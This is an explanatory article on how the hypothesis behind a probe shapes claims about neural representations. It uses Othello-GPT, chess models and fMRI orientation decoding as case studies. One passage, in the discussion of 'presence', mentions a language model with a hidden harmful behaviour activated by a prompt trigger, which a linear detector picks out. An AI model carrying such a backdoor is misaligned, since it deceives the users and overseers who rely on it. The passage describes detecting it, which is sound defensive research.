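# How the choice of probe hypothesis shapes claims about what a neural network represents

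## What a probe is and what its hypothesis states

A probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict some variable from a neural network's internal activity, without changing the network. When the probe predicts well on new examples, researchers often conclude that the network represents the variable, and when it predicts badly, they often conclude that it does not. Both conclusions depend on assumptions about which variable to look for, where in the network, in what form and over which inputs. These assumptions make up the probe hypothesis, and changing any one of them can turn a negative result into a positive one. The technique came from neuroscience, where researchers began applying it to brain scans in the early 2000s, and it is now a standard tool for studying language models.

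### Activations, probes and held-out data

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using learned weights and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer $\ell$ produces for an input $x$ are its activations, which researchers treat as a vector, $h_\ell(x)$. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, text enters as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and every layer holds one such vector per token, so anyone who probes a transformer has to pick a layer and a position in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes these vectors as a shared channel, the residual stream, that each component reads from and adds its own output to.

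Suppose the question is whether a language model distinguishes nouns from verbs. The researcher runs the model on many sentences, records each word's activation vector and pairs it with the correct label, noun or verb. This label is the target variable. The researcher then trains the probe on some of these pairs, adjusting its parameters until its errors are small, and scores it on others, the held-out data. Scoring on held-out data matters because a probe with many parameters can memorise its training examples and learn nothing that carries over to new ones.

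The most common kind is the linear probe:

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the prediction, and the weights $W$ and the constant $b$ are what the probe learns. If the target is a quantity, $g$ leaves the result unchanged. If it is a category, $g$ is usually the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. For a yes-or-no target the probe amounts to one weighted sum and a threshold, so it cuts the space of activations in two with a flat boundary. A variable that such a probe predicts on held-out data is linearly decodable. A probe with a hidden layer inserts an extra step:

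$$\hat{y} = g(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h_\ell + b_1) + b_2)$$

The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear. A usual choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose a layer has two activations, each either 0 or 1, and the target is true when exactly one of them is 1. A linear probe gets at most three of the four combinations right, because no flat boundary separates the true cases from the false ones. A probe with two hidden units can get all four right, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1-h_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2-h_1)$ equals 1 in the true cases and 0 in the false ones. Both probes use the same activations, so the difference in accuracy comes from the assumed form alone.

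### From brain scans to artificial networks

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) puts the number of neurons in a typical voxel of the primary visual cortex at about 40,000. Because single voxels are noisy, researchers long averaged over many of them, which discarded any information in the pattern across voxels. Tong and Pratte (2012) describe how researchers began to use these patterns, first predicting whether people were looking at faces, houses, chairs or other objects by comparing patterns from two halves of an experiment, and then improving the predictions with pattern-classification algorithms.

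Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, applied such an algorithm to a feature that fMRI seemed too coarse to detect. Four volunteers looked at striped gratings in eight orientations. For each orientation, the researchers trained a detector that computed a weighted sum of 400 voxels, and the detector with the highest output gave the prediction. Single voxels responded almost alike to different orientations. On trials left out of training, predictions from the combined voxels missed the true orientation by 18 to 31 degrees (root mean square), depending on the volunteer, against about 53 degrees for guessing. The error was about 30 degrees in the first two visual areas and 46 degrees in area V4, and it reached chance level in a motion-sensitive area.

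One of Kamitani and Tong's controls helps clarify what a probe's score means. They gave the same kind of linear detector the raw pixels of the gratings, and it performed poorly. The pixels fully determine the orientation, but no weighted sum of them recovers it when the stripes' position varies at random. Linear detectors succeeded once the pixels had passed through nonlinear orientation filters that resemble cells in the visual cortex.

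Around 2016, several groups began applying the method to artificial networks. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model. They trained linear probes on successive blocks of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict each picture's category. The error fell almost steadily, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last.

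That result arose because deeper layers had the information about the category in a form that a weighted sum could pick out. They had no more of this information than shallow layers did, since a layer cannot add information about the image. By the data processing inequality, if $X$ leads to $Y$ and $Y$ alone leads to $Z$, then $Z$ contains at most as much information about $X$ as $Y$ does. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference in form with a photograph of a lion and the same image file printed as raw hexadecimal code. Both contain the same information, but a person could react to the lion in time only by seeing the photograph.

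### The parts of a probe hypothesis

If a score depends on so many choices, a claim about representation has to state them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) contains the most explicit attempt so far to do this. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features, meaning properties of the input, as directions in the space of activations. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) had already distinguished a strong form, in which all the features a network uses correspond to linear directions, from a weak form, in which only some do. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative.

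Counterexamples have since told against the strong form. One that Lee and colleagues cite is the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weak form has a different defect: almost nothing could refute it. Whatever counterexample turns up, a defender can reply that this feature was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore replace the general hypothesis with a claim about one feature at a time. In their definition a feature is linearly represented if weights $W$ and a constant $b$ exist such that

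$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\ell_f\left(W\,\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x) + b,\; y_f(x)\right)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x)$ is the activations of model $M$ at location $l$ for input $x$, and $y_f(x)$ is the true value of the target variable. The loss $\ell_f$ measures how wrong a prediction is, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over inputs drawn from a stated distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest average loss that counts as success. If the loss is 1 for a wrong category and 0 for a right one, then $\varepsilon = 0.05$ requires at least 95% accuracy. The definition covers only linear maps, but replacing $W\,\mathrm{emb} + b$ with a function from any other stated family gives the general form of a probe hypothesis.

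Each of these parts can change the result. ResNet-50 shows the effect of location. The best-known example for the target variable is a network trained on the board game Othello, where relabelling the pieces raised the accuracy of linear probes from 62–75% to 99%. The inputs matter too. When simple vector arithmetic was used to solve analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", GloVe, a set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test and less than 30% on a larger one.

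The circular weekdays show how the target variable and the assumed form depend on each other. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle in some plane of the activation space, a linear probe for the day's number, from 0 to 6, captures only about two thirds of the variance, because the last day is next to the first and no weighted sum can jump from 6 back to 0. A linear probe for the two coordinates of the circle is exact. A linear classifier with seven categories is also exact, because each day lies furthest out in its own direction. Whether "the day of the week is linearly represented" is true therefore depends on how the researcher encodes the day.

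The definition requires only that suitable weights exist, whereas an experiment yields one set, fitted to a finite sample. Low held-out error is good evidence that suitable weights exist, but high error is weaker evidence that they do not, because more training data might have led to better weights.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish the claim that a network forms a representation from the claim that it uses one, which researchers often conflate. The inequality above concerns formation, the path from the input to the activations, while use concerns the path from the activations to the output. They test for use by intervening, which means deliberately changing the activations during a run. The network uses the representation if this change produces the corresponding change in its output. A probe by itself covers only the path from the input to the activations.

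### Four claims of rising strength

A researcher who reports a good probe score, or says that a network "represents" something, could be making any of several claims. The weakest is presence, which requires only that some function of the activations, however complicated, predicts the target variable. In *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) recall the neuroscientists' phrase "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could in principle read object categories from the retina, but that would not show that the retina recognises objects. Presence is sometimes enough, though. Barez and colleagues describe a language model with a hidden harmful behaviour activated by a trigger in the prompt. A simple linear detector separated triggered from ordinary inputs with a score above 99%, where the score is the probability of ranking a triggered input above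 an ordinary one and chance is 50%. Such a detector is useful in a warning system even if nobody knows what the network does with the information.

A stronger claim is that the variable is readable in a simple form. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models*, explain this in terms of what a single neuron can do. If a variable is linearly decodable, a neuron that receives enough of the pattern could extract it directly, and neuroscientists call such information explicit. The claim is about what the format allows and does not require that any neuron actually extracts the variable. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) points out that successful decoding also does not show what else the same activity contains.

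The next claim is that one variable describes the activity better than another. High probe accuracy can be misleading here. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a speech model from which probes can extract both the speaker's identity and the speech sounds. Comparing the two scores does not show which variable matters more in the activations, because the tasks differ in difficulty and number of labels, and normalising the scores does not make them comparable. The comparison requires a model that predicts the activations from each variable, which is the reverse of what a probe does.

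The strongest claim is causal use, which means that the network's later computation depends on the encoded variable. De-Wit and colleagues use the example of a thermostat to explain why this claim needs separate evidence. The current in the thermostat's wire carries information only because the heater responds to it, and an engineer who measured the current without knowing how the heater responds could not tell which properties of the current mattered. They argue that brain imaging mostly shows what the experimenter can read from brain activity, whereas the question is what the rest of the cortex can read from it.

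*Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) reports that a linear probe recovered information about which words carry emphasis, beyond what can be predicted from the identity of the word, but the same models did not report this information when prompted. The probe's success shows that the information is present and can be decoded linearly. The failed prompts show that it did not reach the models' answers to that question, though it might still affect other outputs.

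Each of the four claims requires more evidence than the one before it, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. A network can make full use of a variable that it stores nonlinearly, so using a variable does not imply storing it in a simple form.

### Matching the probe to the research goal

Ivanova and colleagues conclude that the right design for a probe depends on the goal. They focus on two design choices, the direction of prediction and the probe's flexibility, meaning the range of functions it can learn. A decoding model predicts the variable from the activations and ignores everything else in them. An encoding model predicts the activations from the variable, so it measures how much of the activity the variable accounts for. They then work through five goals.

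| Research goal | Direction | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether a variable is predictable at all | Decoding | Unlimited |
| Compare sets of variables | Encoding | Unlimited, with safeguards |
| Guide causal interventions | Either | No constraint in theory |
| Determine whether later stages could use the variable | Decoding | Limited to what those stages can compute |
| Discover the structure of the representation | Either | Set by the structural hypothesis, the simpler the better |

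Comparisons need safeguards because a richer set of variables nearly always fits better. A list of every letter in a sentence will predict activations better than the sentence's grammatical labels do, but it will explain very little. If one set of variables completely determines the other, an unlimited probe cannot distinguish between them.

Interventions are also limited, because they don't necessarily show where a network processes the information they remove. If a researcher removes information about parts of speech from an early layer and the network's performance drops, the network evidently depended on that information but may process it several layers later.

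Many neuroscientists use only linear probes to test whether information is usable, on the ground that these probes imitate a downstream reader. Ivanova and colleagues accept this as a reasonable approximation but note that most transformations between layers in language models are nonlinear. The transformer equations given by Barez and colleagues support both points. Attention begins by multiplying the activations by weight matrices, which is a linear readout. The other main component, the multi-layer perceptron, computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, which is the formula of a probe with one hidden layer. If the probe is no wider than that component, a single step of the network could in principle compute whatever the probe computes. Linear decodability is therefore a stricter standard than usability by the next layer, and a researcher who insists on it needs a reason other than usability.

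Restricting the probe makes sense when the goal is to discover structure, because the form of the map is itself the hypothesis. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe (2019) is a linear transformation of word vectors, trained so that the distances between the transformed vectors match the distances between the words in the sentence's grammatical tree. Its success is informative because the restriction left the probe little room to work out the grammar by itself. An unrestricted probe could have learned to parse the sentences, so a high score would have been no evidence about the distances between the vectors.

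## Two descriptions of the Othello board and what each probe found

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with four discs in the centre, and Black moves first. A player must place each new disc so that it and another of their discs enclose a straight line of one or more opposing discs, which then change colour. Discs never leave the board but can change colour many times, so the colour of a square depends on the whole game so far.

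In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer only on lists of moves, each written as the name of a square. Their network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers with 512 activations per position, and it learned to predict the next move from 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93% for an untrained copy. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time. A network that predicts legal moves this well might be computing the state of the board from the moves.

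### Black, white and empty

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be right about 53% of the time. Linear probes on the trained network had an accuracy of 77–80%, depending on the layer, which was only a few points higher than the 71–73% they reached on a network with random weights.

The researchers then gave the probe one hidden layer. Its accuracy on the trained network was 88.7% after the first layer and rose to 98.3% after the seventh. On the random network, the hidden layer raised accuracy by only one to three percentage points. They concluded that the trained network does represent the board and that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

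The inference was reasonable, since the network, the target variable and the inputs had stayed the same and only the assumed form had changed. One objection is that a probe with a hidden layer can do some computing itself. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, suggests that in this experiment the probe, not the network, may have computed the board. The random network partly answers this objection. Its activations also carry traces of the moves, but the same kind of probe could not turn them into a board. The trained network must therefore have done most of the computation, though the probe may have done the last step.

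### Mine, yours and empty

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same trained network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A black disc is then "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. Linear probes for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy, slightly better than the earlier two-layer probes for black and white.

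In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own eight-layer network and tested both labellings on it with linear probes. The table compares their accuracies with those of Li and colleagues, which are converted from error rates.

| Probe and labels | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white, random network (Li and colleagues) | 73.3% | 72.9% | 72.0% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 71.1% |
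| Linear, black/white (Li and colleagues) | 78.1% | 79.5% | 79.4% | 78.4% | 77.8% | 76.9% |
| Two-layer, black/white, random network (Li and colleagues) | 74.5% | 74.6% | 74.2% | 73.8% | 73.8% | 73.6% |
| Two-layer, black/white (Li and colleagues) | 88.7% | 92.5% | 96.6% | 98.2% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Linear, black/white (Hazineh and colleagues) | 75.7% | 75.8% | 75.7% | 75.4% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Linear, mine/yours (Hazineh and colleagues) | 90.8% | 94.8% | 98.3% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

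Nanda and colleagues report a similar comparison, but two of its entries can mislead. In the first column, linear probes score 62.2% for black and white and 90.9% for mine and yours, but the two rows appear to count layers differently. The 90.9% agrees with what Hazineh and colleagues found after the first layer. The 62.2% is barely above the 61.8% scored by naming the most common state of each square at each point in a game, so it is about what one would expect before any layer has run. The 34–37% accuracy that Nanda and colleagues give for a random network is also hard to use, because it is below the 53% scored by always answering "empty". The random-network rows in the table are a better guide.

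The relabelling adds very little information, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" and "yours" into black and white. But the new labels suit the network's task better, because whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player making it. If every disc changed colour and the turn passed to the other player, the legal moves would be the same, so a network that used black and white would have to learn each legal pattern twice, once for each colour.

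The network's attention heads, which carry information from earlier moves to the current position, also fit this description, and this evidence doesn't depend on any probe's accuracy. Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's, so each head skips every second move. Hazineh and colleagues found that these two kinds make up nearly all the heads in the third and fourth layers of their network.

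### Why the first labels defeated a linear probe

A toy model shows how a variable can be perfectly readable under one labelling and invisible to a linear probe under the other. Consider one occupied square. Let $m = +1$ if the disc belongs to the player to move and $m = -1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $p = +1$ if Black is to move and $p = -1$ if White is. The absolute colour, with $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white, is then

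$$c = m\,p$$

Suppose the activations store the owner and the turn along two different directions, $u$ and $v$:

$$h = m\,u + p\,v$$

A linear probe can read $m$ from $h$ exactly. To see what happens with $c$, suppose that $m$ and $p$ are independent and that each is $+1$ half of the time. Since $m^2 = p^2 = 1$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(c, m) = \mathbb{E}[m^2 p] - \mathbb{E}[mp]\,\mathbb{E}[m] = \mathbb{E}[p] = 0$$

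$$\mathrm{Cov}(c, p) = \mathbb{E}[m p^2] - \mathbb{E}[mp]\,\mathbb{E}[p] = \mathbb{E}[m] = 0$$

Any weighted sum of the activations is a weighted sum of $m$ and $p$, so it has zero covariance with the colour. A linear probe that minimises squared error, or the cross-entropy loss that is usual for categories, therefore ends up with weights of zero and gives black and white a probability of one half each. (A boundary drawn by hand could still get three of the four combinations of $m$ and $p$ right, as in the earlier example with two activations, but neither kind of training leads to it.)

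A probe with two hidden units has no difficulty, much as in that example:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(m + p) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-m - p) - 1$$

The result is $+1$ when $m$ and $p$ agree and $-1$ when they differ. A blog post on chess networks, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, attributes this idea to Nanda, who speculated that the nonlinear probe learns to combine "I am playing white" with "this square has my color". If that is right, the objection about the probe's own computing was partly correct, because the probe performed one multiplication after the network had computed all the captures.

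The toy model also shows how a linear probe can get a respectable score without using any information about the disc. Suppose $m = +1$ in 75% of cases instead of half. Since $c = p$ whenever $m = +1$, a probe that uses only whose turn it is gets the colour right 75% of the time. The covariance between $c$ and $p$ rises from 0 to 0.5, so a trained probe will use this correlation.

The resemblance to the real score of about 75% is a coincidence. The real probes classified each square as empty, black or white, and most of their success probably came from the empty squares. Li and colleagues point out that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves played, since an occupied square stays occupied. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could separate empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy after the attention heads of the first layer. A probe that recognised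 every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would score about $0.53 + 0.47 \times 0.5 \approx 0.77$. The linear black/white probes scored close to this, so their results are compatible with almost no information about colour. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) reran the probes on the released network and got a linear black/white score of 74.5%, which is below the roughly 80% that can be reached by tracking who placed each disc and ignoring all captures.

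If every example comes from Black's turns, then $p = 1$ and $c = m$, so a linear probe in the toy model reads disc colour exactly. The same holds for White's turns with the sign reversed. Disc colour can therefore be linearly decodable over the positions where Black is to move, and over those where White is to move, but not over all positions together, because no single set of weights works for both halves.

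### Editing the board inside the network

Both groups of researchers then tested whether the network uses the board their probes had found. Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the two-layer probe's output for that square switched to the opposite colour. They began at the fourth layer and repeated the edit at each later one, because later layers would otherwise partly undo the change using information from the unedited activations. They compared the network's top $N$ predictions with the $N$ moves that would be legal on the edited board, counting the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed.

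In 1,000 positions that can occur in real play, the edit reduced the network's average number of prediction errors, judged by the edited board, from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more impressive because such boards could not have appeared in training.

Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much simpler edit. They added the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at every layer, instead of running many steps of gradient descent. Flipping a disc this way gave 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the nonlinear method and 2.72 without an edit. Removing a disc gave 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 and 2.73 respectively. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*,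 also obtained near-zero errors, both with linear edits and with a more structured probe.

The nonlinear black/white probe had therefore passed the causal test before anyone knew of the simpler description. The toy model explains why, since flipping either $m$ or $p$ flips $c$. Legal moves depend on who owns each disc, so an edit counts as successful only if it changes $m$. A black/white probe can guide such an edit as well as a mine/yours probe can, and the resulting moves are the same. Li and colleagues' experiment was good evidence that the network used the board, but it could not show whether the network stored the board in terms of black and white.

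Hazineh and colleagues made linear edits to one layer at a time and compared the network's outputs with those for the intended board. The edits were most effective in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no visible effect, although the probes were close to their highest accuracy there. The researchers suggest that the network uses the board information from the middle layers and no longer uses the board by the last two. They also trained single-layer networks. Linear probes read the board from these about as well as from the first layer of the deep networks, but edits to the board did not influence the next move as intended. A network with four layers and one attention head per layer behaved like the full-sized one.

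The board does not account for all of Othello-GPT's predictions either. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the network's predicted moves were all correct. From about mid-game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. Simpler rules may be enough at that stage, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But editing the network's representation of the board still worked in the second half of the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit, which suggests that the network combines several methods.

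The linear probes also showed that the network encodes which discs have just changed colour, a variable nobody had been looking for. They detect these discs with an F1 score of up to 97 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of true cases that a probe finds with the share of its detections that are correct.) Subtracting the probe's direction for a disc that had just flipped reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so it did affect the output, but less completely than intervening on the board itself.

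### Looking for a second copy of the board

A network could store the board in more than one way, so a successful mine/yours probe does not rule out a separate record elsewhere in the activations. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested for one in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each square, they trained a linear probe on the activations after layer 5, using 50,000 games, and it reached 99.4% accuracy on new games. A probe with three categories depends on only two independent directions, given by the differences between its three weight vectors. They removed the part of the activations along those two directions and trained a new probe on what was left. Its accuracy was 33%, which they describe as random, and they conclude that the representation is unique.

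The drop is large enough to be convincing, though 33% is a strange figure for ordinary accuracy, since always answering "empty" should give about 53%. Guessing would give 33% if each of the three states counted equally. The conclusion also covers only linear copies at one layer. Removing two directions would leave a second, nonlinear record of the board intact, and a linear probe would miss it. The test does make it unlikely that the mine/yours probe had picked up one of several equally good linear descriptions.

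### The same result in chess

Chess is a harder case, since it has six kinds of piece and the games were played by people rather than generated at random. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks with 8 and 16 layers to predict the next character in 16 million game records. Linear probes then classified each square as empty or as one of twelve pieces, six for each color. The probes were 99.1% accurate on the smaller network and 99.6% on the larger, compared with about 75% on networks with random weights. Accuracy on the random networks is this high partly because many squares are empty and many pieces have not yet moved.

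Karvonen also edited the network's internal board. He found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, to remove the piece from the internal board while leaving the game record unchanged. Across 5,000 positions, 92% of the larger network's moves were then legal on the board without the piece. Without the edit, only about 41% were legal, mostly because the network still moved the missing piece. As in Othello, the result depended on which layer was edited. On the smaller network, editing only layer 5 gave 85.5% legal moves, while editing only the last layer gave 42.5%, hardly better than no edit.

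Karvonen used one set of probes for White's turns and another for Black's. Within either set, "mine" always means the same colour, so the mine/yours and white/black labels differ only in name, and a high score cannot show which fits the chess network better. The deciding evidence comes from Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), who report in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* that linear probes on chess networks had succeeded for mine and yours but not for white and black. That difference can arise only when one probe has to cover both players' turns.

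Researchers have not settled on one labeling practice since then. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses linear probes on chess networks with absolute labels, so a white knight has the same label whichever side is to move, and notes that Nanda and Karvonen did not label pieces this way. A low score from such a probe would be weak evidence that the network does not track the board state.

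### Variables without a known linear description

The Othello board has a linear description, but other variables may not, and the same variable may not have one in every network. Li and colleagues also trained an Othello network on about 112,000 games between human players, and two-layer probes reached at most 90.6% accuracy on it. Karvonen reports that Nanda and colleagues got poor results when they tried their linear methods on a network trained on human games. He suspected that the network had seen too few games, and his success with a far larger set of human chess games supports this. If he is right, the linear description depends on the training as well as on the rules of the game.

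The chess networks provide a more direct warning. Karvonen and colleagues trained linear probes for 15 properties of a position. Several were easy, with F1 scores of 1.00 (here out of 1) for whether the player to move is in check and for whether castling is still allowed. Six scored below 0.95, and some of these did much worse:

| Property of the position | Trained network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
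| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| A fork (an attack on several major pieces) | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| A pin (a piece that cannot move without exposing its king) | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Player to move can capture the queen | 0.66 | 0.00 |

All these properties follow from the positions of the pieces, which the same network encodes almost perfectly. A sufficiently powerful probe could therefore compute forks and pins from the board, whether or not the network ever does. The linear probes' middling scores are still far above those for a random network, so the activations contain some linear information related to forks and pins, but a weighted sum does not recover the properties reliably. Karvonen and colleagues take the scores as a sign that the network does not represent these properties linearly, and say that further experiments are needed to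 find out whether it represents them at all.

The Othello case also raises the possibility that the network has a linear direction for some related property that nobody has tried. Nanda and colleagues call the general danger "projecting our preconceptions" and illustrate it with gravity. Suppose a network that calculates the gravitational force between two objects has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between them. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly and squared distance linearly. Since Newton's law uses the square, squared distance may be the natural description for the network, even though a researcher would probably look for distance.

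## What a successful probe has picked up

A good probe score can be as misleading as a poor one. A probe succeeds whenever the activations contain something that varies with the target variable across the examples, even if it is a different variable. The most detailed analysis of this problem concerns brain scans, but much of it also applies to artificial networks.

### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists often reason that if they can decode information from patterns of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the patterns represent it. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this principle the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. They use a modest notion of representation: an internal state represents something if it carries information about it and plays a role in the system because it carries that information. They reconstruct the reasoning behind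 the dictum as follows:

1. If a classifier can tell apart the activity patterns from two experimental conditions, the patterns contain information about the conditions.
2. The brain represents things in population codes, which are patterns across many neurons, and it has to read its own codes. Some method must therefore be able to decode whatever a pattern represents.
3. A representation is a state that carries information about its causes in a format the rest of the system can use.
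4. Linear classifiers resemble the brain's own way of reading its codes, since a single neuron can compute a weighted sum of its inputs.
5. Information that a linear classifier can decode is therefore in a usable format, and successful decoding is good evidence that the patterns represent it.

The argument depends on the comparison between linear classifiers and neurons, which Ritchie and colleagues reject. Without this comparison, the premises imply that a represented variable is decodable, but not the converse.

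Researchers already reject the dictum for nonlinear classifiers. Kamitani and Tong warned in 2005 that the results of such methods may reflect properties of the algorithm rather than the brain. Ritchie and colleagues call these classifiers "greedy" because they use any information that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. They argue that linear classifiers are greedy too. A neuron could compute a weighted sum of its inputs, but that doesn't show that any neuron computes the particular sum a classifier finds. Kamitani and Tong fitted their detectors' 400 weights only to separate the orientations, and nothing tied those weights to connections in the brain.

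Successful decoding does not show that the information lies in the pattern across voxels. Ritchie and colleagues cite simulations by Davis and colleagues in which a classifier reliably decoded a signal that was not a multi-voxel pattern and that conventional analyses of average activity had missed.

Some decoding studies reach conclusions that do not depend on the dictum. Williams and colleagues showed people objects at the edge of their visual field and decoded the objects' shape from the part of the primary visual cortex (V1) that serves the centre of gaze. They concluded that this area receives feedback from elsewhere in the brain, which requires only that the area contain information about the objects' shape.

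### Orientation and motion in the visual cortex

V1 is a good test of the dictum because recordings from single cells have established much of what V1 represents. Neurons that prefer the same orientation sit together in columns. Columns for different orientations lie side by side (de Lange and Ekman, 2018, *Framing orientation selectivity*). Ritchie and colleagues put the columns' scale at about 2 mm in humans. A typical voxel is larger than that in every direction, so it should contain neurons with different preferences. Linear classifiers nevertheless decode orientation from V1, and researchers have proposed three explanations.

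One possible explanation for the classifier's success is sampling bias. A voxel may happen to contain slightly more neurons that prefer some orientations than others, and a classifier can combine many of these slight imbalances. If so, the classifier does pick up information from the orientation columns, though indirectly.

Another possible source of the orientation signal is radial bias. V1 maps the visual field, and its voxels tend to respond more strongly to stripes that point towards the centre of gaze. Vertical stripes therefore produce more activity in the parts of the map for the areas above and below the centre, and horizontal stripes produce more in the parts for the left and right. A classifier could use this coarse pattern to tell orientations apart without using the orientation columns.

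The last explanation concerns the edges of the stimulus. Gratings in these experiments often fill a ring around the centre of gaze, and the stripes stop abruptly at its edges. This changes the local contrast by an amount that depends on the angle between the stripes and the edge, so a voxel that covers the edge can appear to prefer an orientation even if its neurons have no such preference. Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018), in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*, found that this effect strongly influences the apparent preferences of voxels. For a ring, their model predicts the radial pattern that earlier researchers had attributed to the neurons. It also predicts the mixture of radial and tangential preferences found in an earlier experiment that added angular edges to the ring. Kamitani and Tong's control with raw pixels does not rule out an edge effect,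 because the effect appears only after a nonlinear step that measures contrast.

Other evidence suggests that edges are only part of the explanation. In *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* (2017), researchers divided the 2 mm voxels of a small patch of V1 into two sets with opposite preferences and could decode orientation from either set. Radial and edge effects vary smoothly across V1, so they should not give neighbouring voxels opposite preferences. The result therefore points to a contribution from finer patterns. *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* (2022) used natural scenes instead of gratings and modelled the orientations in each image explicitly. It found reliable coarse-scale tuning, which supports a coarse pattern that comes from the neurons themselves. A classifier in an ordinary grating experiment may therefore draw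 on all three sources, and its accuracy does not show how much each contributes.

Decoding accuracy gives the wrong ranking of brain areas by their specialisation for motion. Most cells in MT+, or V5, respond selectively to the direction of motion. In V1, fewer than half the neurons are sensitive to motion, and V1 has no columns for direction. Yet Ritchie and colleagues report that classifiers in a study by Seymour and colleagues reached 86% accuracy in V1 and only 65% in MT+. Other researchers later found a response bias for direction in V1 and its neighbours but not in MT+, which appears to explain the difference. The classifiers probably did better in V1 because of how its activity varies from voxel to voxel.

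### Objections and a proposed repair

Ritchie and colleagues cite examples from experiments and reviews as evidence that scientists do believe the dictum. One is Kriegeskorte and Kievit's definition, under which a property is explicitly represented if a linear combination of neural activities can read it out. The inference was still in use in 2023, when *Canonical template tracking* stated that decoding above chance informs researchers about the content of brain representations.

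The dictum is also hard to defend by restricting it to the areas with the highest decoding accuracy. Under that restriction, the motion results would make V1 the better candidate for representing motion. Poor decoding would also count as evidence that an area lacks a representation, even though it often isn't.

Linking the decoded information to behaviour is more promising. In another experiment by Williams and colleagues, people judged the shapes of objects. The researchers could decode an object's category from early visual areas whether or not people answered correctly, but from a later area, the lateral occipital cortex, only when they answered correctly. This suggests that only the later area's information guided the answers. Ritchie and colleagues consider such evidence useful but insufficient, because information can correlate with behaviour without driving it. For example, activity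 in V1 predicts whether someone perceives a certain visual illusion, but they attribute this to the influence of early processing on later stages, which may have to reformat the information before it can affect behaviour.

Their repair is to use the structure of the activity to predict behaviour through a psychological model. Psychologists have long represented stimuli as points in a space where similar stimuli lie close together, and used distances in this space to predict people's choices and reaction times. If the activity patterns form a space with the same structure, the same models should work there. One such model predicts that people respond faster to stimuli that lie further from the boundary between two categories. For a linear classifier, that distance is

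$$d(x) = \frac{|w \cdot h(x) + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

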